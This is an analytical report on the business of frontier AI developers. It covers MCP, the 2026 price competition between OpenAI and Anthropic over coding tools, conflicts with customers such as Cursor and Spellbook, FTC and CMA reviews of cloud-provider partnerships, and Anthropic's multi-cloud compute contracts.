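Customers also move quickly to new models. Models that Anthropic had released in the six months before September produced more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to Lorica. A company that skipped a generation to save on research would soon be selling models that few of its customers wanted. Anthropic also loses revenue when it enforces its usage policies and commercial terms. Between 5% and 7% of its revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking them.

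### The Model Context Protocol

An agent needs access to a company's information and programs. Until late 2024, each AI developer had its own way of connecting a model to outside software, so programmers had to build 500 separate links to connect five assistants to 100 programs. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared set of rules for these connections that anyone can use for free. Each assistant and each program has to support the rules only once, so the same job takes 105 pieces of work instead of 500.

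Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code why customers of an online shop can't pay. The shop keeps a record of errors and has set up an MCP server, a small program that gives agents access to it. The process then runs as follows:

1. Claude Code connects to the server and receives a list of available actions, such as searching the errors by date, with the details each one requires.
2. Claude Code sends the list to the model together with the programmer's question.
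3. The model produces a request to search for payment errors since yesterday.
4. Claude Code passes the request to the server, which runs the search and returns the results.
5. The model reads the results and uses them to look for the fault in the code.

Because the model never connects to the error record directly, the shop can limit which actions the server offers, and Claude Code can ask the programmer for approval before carrying one out.

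OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced support soon afterwards. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

Anthropic had more to gain from a shared standard than OpenAI or Google did. In 2024, a software company with time to build only one connection would probably have chosen ChatGPT, which had far more users than Claude. Under MCP, the same connection works with both, although this also makes it easier for Anthropic's customers to leave. Google needed outside connections less, because it already owned Gmail, Docs and Calendar.

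MCP also increases token use, since every document or search result that an agent fetches is more text for the model to read. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from tokens, so it benefits even without controlling the standard. OpenAI benefits in the same way, so MCP can enlarge the market without increasing Anthropic's share of it. Anthropic still passed OpenAI in revenue after OpenAI had adopted the protocol, and then lost some large customers to OpenAI even though both companies supported it.

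### OpenAI's discounts and Google's coding tools

OpenAI answered Claude Code with Codex, releasing a version for the terminal in April 2025 and one that ran in its own data centres in May. For the next year OpenAI was mostly trying to catch up. In June 2026 it offered companies two free months of Codex if they gave up a competing tool, along with a program that moved their settings across in one click, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026). Within hours, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50% until 13 July.

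OpenAI then cut prices. It halved the price of new models for customers who reached them through intermediaries such as OpenRouter, and offered large buyers private discounts. The results appeared in The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*, which reported that Anthropic's share of the coding work at Rippling, a maker of human resources software, had fallen sharply since May. Parekh summarises this and other cases from The Information's reporting:

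| Customer | Change by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rippling, human resources software | OpenAI's share of coding work rose from 16% to 52%; Anthropic's fell from 57% to 18% |
| Replit, a coding app | Moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI for a discount of over 30% on a contract worth more than $100 million a year |
| CodeRabbit, a code-review service | Replaced Anthropic with OpenAI as its main supplier |
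| DataCamp, online training | Received an offer of 40% off OpenAI's models if it replaced Claude Code with Codex |
| Atomicwork, IT support software | Expected to spend almost $300,000 on Codex this year, up from almost nothing, and about $2 million on Claude Code |
| A US bank | Doubled its ChatGPT seats to 500 for the same $40,000 or so a year |

These customers are not typical, since they appeared in articles about companies turning to OpenAI. Anthropic's total revenue still grew by almost half in the third quarter, and one company in the table, Atomicwork, was spending about seven times as much on Claude Code as on Codex. But Replit and Rippling are large buyers, and their decisions show that a strong position in May gave a supplier little advantage by October.

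Rippling's chief executive said the company switched because of price. Mowshowitz gives more weight to quality, noting that people disliked three of Anthropic's Opus models in a row while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Both explanations can be true, because customers will pay more for a clearly better model but ask for a discount when the difference is small.

Token prices can also mislead buyers, because a model that costs half as much per token as another saves the customer nothing if it needs twice as many tokens to fix the same bug. Altman advertised OpenAI's September models as "half the price per token, and even less per task". Anthropic said in its prospectus that a task cost about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. Each company chose its own comparison, so buyers have to test the models on their own work to find out which is cheaper.

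OpenAI and Anthropic also treat large contracts differently. An Anthropic customer that commits to spending a certain amount, perhaps several million dollars a year, gets a discount of about 15%. Anthropic ends the discount as soon as the customer has used up that amount, so tokens that cost 85 cents go up to $1, an increase of 18%. OpenAI keeps its discount through the end of the next calendar month to give the customer time to negotiate. Amazon, Microsoft and Google typically continue their cloud discounts until the contract ends.

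Anthropic had two reasons to be strict about discounts. It was short of computing capacity for most of 2026, so discounting extra use meant selling scarce capacity cheaply, and it was about to show investors its profit margins. The policy also lost Anthropic business. Replit had planned to stay, but Anthropic would not extend an earlier discount unless Replit committed to spend more. OpenAI could be more generous only because its investors were willing to cover large losses.

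Companies had become more careful about AI spending by then. Axios reported in June that the consultancy Bain had surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that "the value didn't arrive". Amazon, Microsoft and the software makers Figma and Workday began discounting their AI products, according to The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI*.

Google has competed for programmers with several products. Its main coding agent, Antigravity, came out with Gemini 3 in November 2025. It is a code editor in which a programmer can supervise several agents at once, and at launch it offered Claude as well as Gemini. In July 2025 Google had paid $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its leaders. In October 2026 Google launched the Gemini agent, which is meant for other office work and chooses a model for the user, according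 to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*. At Rippling, OpenAI and Anthropic together did 70% of the coding work that month, leaving at most 30% for Google and all other suppliers.

### Several suppliers and the cost of switching

Large companies commonly buy from more than one AI developer. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% said their companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. But Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in mid-2025 that only 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier.

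Both surveys predate the price war of 2026, in which some customers switched providers quickly. Replit changed its code in a few hours and moved its products in a few days, less time than it had spent negotiating its previous contract with Anthropic.

Replit is what Parekh calls a wholesale buyer, a company that resells models inside its own app. These companies have the most to gain from a cheaper supplier. Suppose one charges a user $20 a month and pays $15 for tokens. A 30% discount on tokens would raise what it keeps from $5 to $9.50. A bank whose staff use an assistant for occasional questions would save far less, and might decide that the savings didn't justify retraining its staff.

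Much of the work of switching models is checking that the new one is good enough. Spellbook, a Canadian start-up that sells contract-review software to lawyers, uses Anthropic's Fable model to generate criteria for a good review. Its legal engineers and other experts then do a manual review, and the company looks for the models that behave most like Fable. In one test, it runs the same contract through a model ten times to see whether the model finds the same problems each time, according to a case study by Anthropic. Programmers can automate much of this checking, but legal work needs expert reviewers. Legal Geek's *AI game plans* notes that switching models is not straightforward in highly regulated fields such as law.

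A company that has built such tests can reuse them on every new model, so switching a second time takes less work than the first. OpenAI's migration tool and MCP reduce the remaining work. Anthropic therefore has to offer better models than its rivals, or at least competitive prices, to keep customers who can measure the difference.

Some of the largest buyers want to stop depending on outside models. Hale (2026) reports in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* that both companies are trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude. Both are developing their own alternatives, as is Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin. Patience argues that models whose weights anyone can download can hold down prices without winning much of the market, because a buyer only has to be able to threaten to use them.

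### Competing with one's own customers

When Anthropic released Claude Code, it began to compete with Cursor, which was buying tokens from it. At a gross margin of 75%, tokens with a list price of $1 would cost Anthropic about 25 cents to produce, while Cursor would pay 85 cents for them with a 15% discount. If Anthropic sold those tokens to Claude Code subscribers for 40 cents, it would still cover its serving costs, but Cursor would lose 45 cents by matching the price. SemiAnalysis found that subscriptions provide far more use than the same money buys through the API, which suggests that companies in Cursor's position do face this problem.

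A supplier can also cut off a customer because of who owns it, or might soon own it, rather than how it uses the models. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. In August 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI proposed to remove its models from Cursor on 12 November, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026). Cursor had been moving business from Anthropic to OpenAI and to SpaceX's own Grok models.

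The conflict has since spread from programming to law. On 2 February 2026, Anthropic released a legal plug-in for Cowork, and shares in legal publishers fell sharply the same day. RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, had its worst day since 1988, according to *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI (2026 Guide)* (Pajkovic, 2026). Anthropic later released Claude for Legal, which competes directly with Spellbook in contract review. Sacra, citing Forbes, reports that Spellbook then moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI.

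Spellbook did not immediately lose its customers when Anthropic entered the market. Its weekly product demonstrations for lawyers rose from about 200 in December to 450 after the news about Claude's legal tools, according to Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos*. The figures come from Spellbook and count demonstrations rather than sales, but they suggest that publicity for Claude made more lawyers look for legal software, including Spellbook's. Moving to OpenAI doesn't remove the conflict, since OpenAI sells its own office agents and could enter the same market.

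Start-ups also complain that AI developers keep their best technology for their own products. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the building blocks it sells to customers "are the same ones we use to build our own applications". That is fairly consistent with how it sells its most restricted model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, but Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, has the same underlying model with different safeguards. A start-up that reviews contracts, for example, probably loses little by not having access to Mythos 5.1.

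The answer is less convincing on timing and price. Anthropic's product teams can prepare for a model before its release, while most customers have to wait. A few weeks' advantage matters when models less than six months old bring in most of the revenue. Access to the same building blocks does not help a start-up much if the start-up pays several times what those building blocks cost Anthropic.

Start-ups can reduce this disadvantage if they don't need the best model for every task. Anysphere built Composer 2.5, Cursor's own coding model, on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Anysphere can run Composer without paying Anthropic or OpenAI for each token, and neither company can withdraw it.

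## What cloud providers and AI developers exchange

OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on computing rented from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which compete with them by developing their own AI models. The three cloud providers have also invested in the two developers, under contracts that cover far more than money and shares.

### The three partnerships in January 2025

The FTC staff report of January 2025 gives the most detailed account of these contracts. A year earlier, the FTC had ordered the five companies to hand over their agreements, documents explaining why they made them, and any analysis of the effect on competition. It used a legal power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and staff added public reports up to the date of publication.

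Staff removed most names and figures to protect trade secrets. Many findings therefore concern "at least one" partnership, and readers cannot tell whether that means Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Staff also collected documents only from the five companies, not from the start-ups and smaller cloud providers that the deals might harm. Staff could describe the contracts but not measure their effect on competition.

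The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, or CMA, disclosed more terms when it reviewed the same partnerships. Together, the two agencies' documents give this picture of what was public by January 2025:

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $13.75bn | $8bn | $2.55bn |
| Developer's cloud spending commitment | "Billions" | At least $4bn, plus any tied to the second $4bn | At least $3bn |
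| Investor's stake | Share of profits, up to a cap | Investment convertible into non-voting shares | Non-voting shares and convertible notes |
| Say in the company | Board observer, December 2023 to July 2024 | Consultation; early notice of a possible takeover | Consultation |
| Exclusive supply of computing | Yes, loosened in January 2025 | No, but Amazon is the primary provider | No |
| Licence to use the models | Exclusive, with exceptions | Non-exclusive | None disclosed |
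| Chips | OpenAI helped test Microsoft's Maia | Joint work on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia | Anthropic uses Google's TPUs |
| Resale platform | Azure | Bedrock | Vertex AI |

The investments total $24.3 billion. This includes money the investors had promised but not necessarily paid, such as the "up to $2 billion" Google agreed to in October 2023.

Microsoft had the strongest terms. It first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI had nothing on sale. Its licence covered OpenAI's technology except for certain parts, including anything to do with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of work. OpenAI kept the same rights for itself. Two cloud companies competed to supply Anthropic, which probably helped it avoid exclusivity.

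### What each side gives

The investor receives a financial stake in the developer. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion, about seven times what it had invested. According to press reports cited by FTC staff, all three partnerships also gave the cloud provider part of the revenue from its partner's models, including sales through the developer's own API. Microsoft also shared revenue with OpenAI.

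Some investors also get a say in AI developers' decisions. Amazon and Google can advise Anthropic's managers on important business questions. If someone tries to take control of Anthropic, Amazon has a right to be told first and given time to make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*. Influence can also come through shared board members, such as Reid Hoffman, who sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years.

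Besides cash, AI developers mainly get discounted computing. Some of their discounts were much larger than those cloud providers advertise, although Google publicly offered about 56% off certain AI chips to anyone who signed up for three years. FTC staff did not know what other large customers had negotiated privately, so they could not say whether the developers paid unusually little. Microsoft also built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI, which it said in 2020 was one of the five most powerful publicly known supercomputers.

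In exchange, the provider may limit where the developer buys computing or sells its models. Exclusivity is the strictest limit. A milder one is a parity clause, which requires the developer to treat the provider's platform and its own equally. For example, the developer cannot release a new model through its own API before the provider can offer it, or keep a better version for its direct customers. At least one partnership effectively had such a clause. One provider also sought equal prices, equal marketing and equal commission for the developer's sales staff, who would then have no reason to steer customers towards the developer's own API.

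Cloud providers also learn from their partners. One provider called its partnership a "bridge" that it would use until its own model was competitive. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. In at least one partnership, employees of one company could work mostly inside the other, and one company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

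Cloud providers also receive commercial information from AI developers. At least one provider saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. Another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", useful for deciding where to build data centres and what to put in them.

Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design company, on new versions of Trainium, a chip for training and running AI models. Anthropic can report what slows its models down so that Amazon can change the next version. Anthropic then gets chips that suit its models, and Amazon gets a better product to rent to others. At least one provider also wanted to keep a leading developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

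Resale gives the developer access to companies that already have a cloud account. A bank that uses Amazon's cloud can add Claude through Bedrock without negotiating a separate contract with Anthropic. The provider can see how often customers use each model on its platform, including models from developers it has no partnership with. Microsoft's platform had nearly 1,700 models by mid-2024. At least one provider compared usage of its own models with usage of other companies' models and based business decisions on the results.

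### Circular spending

FTC staff call it "circular spending" when a developer spends much of an investor's money on that investor's cloud services. A hypothetical example shows how this affects the cost of investing.

A cloud provider invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends 75% of the money, or $3 billion, on the provider's cloud. The provider's margin on cloud services is 50%, so supplying them costs it $1.5 billion. It has paid out $4 billion, received $3 billion and spent $1.5 billion, which leaves a net cash outlay of $2.5 billion:

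4 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.5) = 2.5

The provider keeps the whole stake, so each dollar of equity has cost it 62.5 cents. Its cloud business also reports $3 billion of revenue that came from the provider's own investment. The developer ends up with $3 billion of computing and $1 billion in cash.

The proportion in the real deals may have been higher than 75%. Anthropic's first commitment to Amazon, $4 billion over five years, equalled Amazon's first investment. Its commitment to Google, at least $3 billion, exceeded Google's entire investment of $2.55 billion. At the same hypothetical 50% margin, Amazon's net outlay on its first $4 billion would be $2 billion, and Google's would be about $1.05 billion.

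The calculation assumes that the developer's purchases bring the provider extra profit. When chips are scarce, as they were in 2023 and 2024, the provider could have sold the same computing to someone else. If another customer would have paid the same price, the developer's purchases added no profit, and the stake cost the provider the full $4 billion.

Discounts also raise the provider's net outlay. If the developer pays 30% less than the usual price, services that cost the provider 50 cents sell for 70 cents instead of a dollar. The provider's margin falls from 50% to about 29%, and its net outlay rises to about $3.1 billion.

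Timing also matters, because the provider invests and builds data centres early, while the developer pays over several years. The sum also leaves out the provider's share of the developer's revenue, its resale fees, and any change in the value of the stake. If the developer fails, the stake may be worth nothing, but the provider still has the data centres. One provider wrote in an internal document that if its partner defaulted, it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself.

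FTC staff found documents from more than one company that linked investments to cloud contracts, including one that listed the cloud commitment first among the reasons for a partnership. At least one provider has said publicly that separate teams made its investment and cloud contract decisions separately. Separate teams could still have negotiated the details, but that list makes it hard to believe that the investment decision was independent of the cloud contract.

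### Contractual and technical switching costs

A developer's existing contract can be one obstacle to changing cloud providers. While Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive provider, for example, OpenAI could not simply rent chips from Google, even if Google had spare capacity and Microsoft did not.

Developers use Amazon's Neuron software to run models on its Trainium chips, but Neuron does not work with Nvidia's chips. A developer that has built its systems around Trainium would therefore have to rewrite part of its software and test it again before switching to Nvidia. It also could not take the Trainium chips to another cloud provider, because Amazon rents them out but does not sell them.

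Suppose a developer has committed to pay provider A $1 billion for computing, whether or not it uses the service, and provider B offers the same amount of computing for $800 million. Moving to B would add $800 million to the developer's costs. If the developer had no such commitment but had to spend $150 million adapting its software, moving would save it $50 million. But a delay of several months could cost more than the move saved, since customers quickly switch to newer models.

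OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud. FTC staff suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later, citing a December 2020 change to public code that an OpenAI engineer labelled "move to azure". This is weak evidence of how long such a move has to take, because the code belonged to GPT-2, an older model that OpenAI may have had little reason to move quickly.

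A cloud provider and an AI developer can agree to remove contractual limits on using other providers, as Microsoft and OpenAI partly did in January 2025. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, which lets it supply the capacity before OpenAI turns to anyone else. It kept exclusivity over the computing behind OpenAI's API. Even after a contract changes, engineers still have to adapt the developer's software to run on another provider's systems.

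### The case that the deals harm competition

In the FTC's announcement of the report, then-chair Lina Khan said the deals can lock developers in to one supplier, leave start-ups without things they need to build AI, and expose sensitive information in ways that weaken fair competition.

Lock-in can harm other cloud providers as well as the developer. Leading AI developers are among the largest buyers of computing, and a provider that cannot sell to them has less reason to build the data centres it needs to compete. Lock-in can also limit whom the developer works with. The CMA found that Microsoft's control of OpenAI's computing had affected OpenAI's ability to work with some companies that used other clouds.

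The evidence on access to computing comes mainly from 2023, when AI developers reported waiting months for chips. One cloud provider wrote that year that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed many chips for a short time but could not sign long contracts. According to another internal document, quoted in a blog post by FTC staff, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, which was "driving hoarding behavior". Chips would have been scarce even without the partnerships, because demand exceeded supply. But an investor has a reason to serve its own partner first, and doing so makes the partner's competitors wait longer.

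A cloud provider's access to a developer's data could weaken competition even without contractual restrictions. For example, a provider that saw banks on its platform switching to a small, cheap model for sorting documents could build a similar model and offer it for slightly less, without having paid to discover the demand. Developers would then gain less from finding new uses for AI. FTC staff found that providers received this kind of information, and one company's documents mention the risk of partners "cloning" a developer's research. Staff gave no example of a provider using a partner's data to take that partner's customers.

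The CMA was also concerned that Microsoft might withhold OpenAI's models from competing cloud providers and software companies. A company that wanted those models would then have to use Microsoft's cloud even if it preferred Amazon's. The risk depends on how much customers care about a particular model when they choose a cloud. In January 2025, the CMA provisionally found that access to models had not yet been a strong reason for choosing a cloud provider.

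### The case that the deals help new developers

The opposing argument is that training a frontier model costs so much that few investors could supply both the money and the chips. One of the five companies wrote that only a small number of developers could surpass the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way to get enough computing power. Without such deals, the leading models might all have come from companies that were already very large.

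OpenAI and Anthropic also began competing with their investors. In August 2023, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft told the CMA was aimed directly at Microsoft's business customers. Ferguson (2025) wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that AI may be "the most significant challenge to Big Tech firms' dominance" since those firms became dominant. He also warned that the FTC must not let Big Tech firms control AI developers to weaken that challenge.

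The success of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that partnering with a cloud provider did not stop a developer from becoming a strong competitor. Their success is much weaker evidence about developers without a partner, who would suffer most of the harm if cloud providers gave their partners chips first. The FTC's documents do not include start-ups that failed because they could not rent enough computing power.

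The benefits of investment also do not justify every term attached to it, such as giving the supplier exclusivity or weekly revenue data. FTC staff could not tell whether the developers could have obtained the same money and computing without such terms. Amazon and Google both invested billions in Anthropic without exclusivity, which suggests that this term, at least, was unnecessary. OpenAI may have had fewer alternatives in 2019, but by October 2024 it could raise $6.6 billion in a round that included the investment firm Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia as well as Microsoft. A term that was fair when a young company was short of money can restrict competition once other investors are willing to fund it.

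### Disagreement within the FTC

The five commissioners voted unanimously to publish the staff report, but two of them objected to its section on possible harms. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) agreed that the report gave a more detailed understanding of the partnerships than was previously available. She wrote that it left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI. She also proposed studying whether contracts between such companies contain terms that restrict free speech in the products people use.

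Holyoak shared Ferguson's more detailed objection to the section on harms. Ferguson argued that a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and he advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Staff had largely conceded the point by stating that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. The objection applies to the predictions about lock-in and access to chips, but not to the findings about what the contracts contain, which both commissioners accepted.

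### The UK merger reviews

The CMA can review a partnership as a merger only if one company has gained enough influence over another. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* describes three levels of influence. An investor with "material influence" can affect a company's commercial policy, and an investor with "de facto control" can decide that policy in practice. The highest level is full legal control. The deal must also be large enough, measured by the target company's UK sales or by a combined share of at least 25% of some UK market.

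The CMA looked at the three partnerships in the FTC study and at Microsoft's deals with two smaller developers, Inflection and Mistral. Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* reports the outcomes for the latter two deals.

| Deal | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | Not a merger | The agreements did not make Mistral dependent on Microsoft |
| Microsoft and Inflection | A merger, cleared in September 2024 | Inflection had little presence in the UK |
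| Amazon and Anthropic | Outside the merger rules | Too small in the UK; no conclusion on influence |
| Google and Anthropic | Not a merger, November 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Not a new merger, March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no later change of control |

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, for several reasons. Google had no votes and no board seat, other investors had similar rights to be consulted, and Anthropic had arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. Internal documents showed frequent contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it concerned technical matters.

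Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was much harder to judge. The CMA began looking into it after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had less than an hour's notice of the announcement. It then hired Altman and offered jobs to any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him, and most of the staff threatened to leave. OpenAI announced Altman's return four days after his dismissal. The CMA concluded that he might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff had also played an important part.

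During the CMA's review of its relationship with Microsoft, OpenAI first told the regulator that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but later named five critical inputs over which Microsoft had some form of leverage. It also gave examples of how Microsoft had used that leverage. In early 2023, for instance, OpenAI asked Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI made a deal with Apple, and it found new investors and other sources of computing.

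The CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft had gained that influence in 2019, and its legal position had not changed enough since then to qualify for a merger review. The CMA had not investigated in 2019 because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK, and by 2023 it was too late to do so.

These decisions are weak evidence that the deals are harmless, because only the Inflection review assessed whether a deal reduced competition. The CMA said its decision on Microsoft and OpenAI "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise".

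Regulators could still use other powers. When the OpenAI review ended, Microsoft also faced a UK investigation into its cloud services, according to Bloomberg. The CMA had provisionally found in that investigation that Microsoft, Amazon and Google held strong positions in the supply of computing for AI. In the United States, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025) that the FTC report's significance was uncertain, because the Trump administration's emphasis on AI innovation seemed to be changing the agency's priorities.

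## How cloud money shaped each company

At the start of 2025 OpenAI depended on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. By the spring of 2026 Microsoft and Amazon had each invested in both developers, and each developer was renting computing from several companies. The computing contracts had grown much larger than the investments that came with them, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to pay for most of the computing with money from other sources.

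### OpenAI's move away from Microsoft

Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI's computing and sales in three steps:

| Agreement | Where OpenAI could buy new computing | Where customers could buy its API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | From others, if Microsoft declined to supply it | From OpenAI or Microsoft |
| October 2025 | From anyone | From OpenAI or Microsoft |
| April 2026 | From anyone | From OpenAI or any cloud provider |

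Oracle gained most from the first step. OpenAI expected to share the costs of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan, with its partners Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. In July 2025 OpenAI agreed to rent 4.5 gigawatts of capacity from Oracle, more than twice what OpenAI had running at the end of that year. The Wall Street Journal put the contract at $300 billion over about five years. Unlike Microsoft, Oracle had no frontier model of its own to promote.

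In October 2025 Microsoft exchanged its capped share of OpenAI's profits for about 27% of the company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, nearly ten times what Microsoft had invested. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right to supply new capacity before anyone else could. Six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion, seven-year contract for Nvidia chips in Amazon's data centres. OpenAI no longer needed Microsoft's consent to buy from Amazon, but Amazon still could not sell OpenAI's API to its customers.

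Amazon became an investor in OpenAI in February 2026, when OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Nearly three quarters of the money came from companies that sell chips or computing to OpenAI. Amazon promised $15 billion at once and the rest if OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its Amazon contract and agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon also gained the right to sell Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing a company's AI agents.

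The April 2026 revision of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 and a capped share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030. A bank that stored its data with Amazon could now buy OpenAI's API there, as it had been able to buy Claude since 2023.

This restriction may be another reason OpenAI lost ground among business customers. In 2025 Anthropic made almost half its sales through Amazon and Google, where companies could not buy OpenAI's leading models. But Anthropic's other sales also grew about ninefold that year, so access to the two clouds cannot be the whole explanation.

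New contracts only slowly changed which suppliers OpenAI paid, because data centres take years to build. Microsoft still received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI secured up to about 8 gigawatts from a complex in Pike County, Ohio, but only the first 0.8 gigawatts should be ready by 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Nvidia agreed to back the first phase with as much as $105 billion. OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft, but it relies on Nvidia for chips, investment and support for its data centres.

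### Anthropic's clouds and chips

Anthropic runs Claude on three main kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors. Maintaining software for each is expensive, but Anthropic can take capacity wherever it becomes available, and no supplier can threaten to cut off all its computing. In October 2025 Anthropic arranged to use up to a million TPUs. By the spring of 2026 it was also using more than a million Trainium2 chips, according to index.vn's *Anthropic commits over VND 26 quadrillion to Amazon to expand Claude*.

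In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion at the same time. Microsoft also began selling Claude to its cloud customers, so it earned money from both OpenAI and OpenAI's main competitor.

Amazon and Google responded with larger deals of their own in the spring of 2026. The main terms of Anthropic's contracts in the autumn were:

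| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave | Supplier's new financing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google | $10bn, with more available |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon | $5bn, with up to $15bn more |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered | Up to $5bn, agreed in 2025 |
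| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | – |

The amounts and dates come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Zinner puts Google's further financing at up to $20 billion, while Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, gives $30 billion. The amount falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the public offering, which may explain the difference.

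By Zinner's lower figure, Google and Amazon could invest up to $50 billion under these deals, or 22% of the $231.3 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with them. In 2023 the investments and the spending commitments were about equal. The invested money still returns to Google and Amazon as cloud spending, but it can no longer pay for most of Anthropic's computing.

Amazon and Google also attached conditions to their later payments. Amazon pays in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity. Google can defer some of its financing if Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months falls below certain targets. Zinner notes that Anthropic has exceeded these targets so far. If revenue fell below them, however, Google could delay the money when Anthropic needed it most.

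Amazon holds another $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans, which it could not convert into shares without owning more than 12% of Anthropic. It can recover this money by keeping some of what it owes Anthropic under other contracts. For example, if Amazon owed Anthropic $1 billion when a $1 billion loan fell due, it could cancel both debts.

Anthropic has also begun to lease chips for data centres built for its own use. Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, leases Anthropic equipment and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest, and Rijo found that the interest is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. This credit is expensive, but it lets Anthropic use the chips before its customers' payments cover the rent.

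### The SpaceX contract

SpaceX, which develops Grok, also owns data centres full of Nvidia chips. It first agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to capefearadvisors. The companies later expanded the deal, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, probably in December 2026.

Anthropic could owe far less than the maximum of $120.5 billion, because either side can end the two underlying agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that finish in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, it would leave one agreement by early April and the other by the end of May. Even at the full $3.1 billion a month, it would pay less than $19 billion from December to the end of May.

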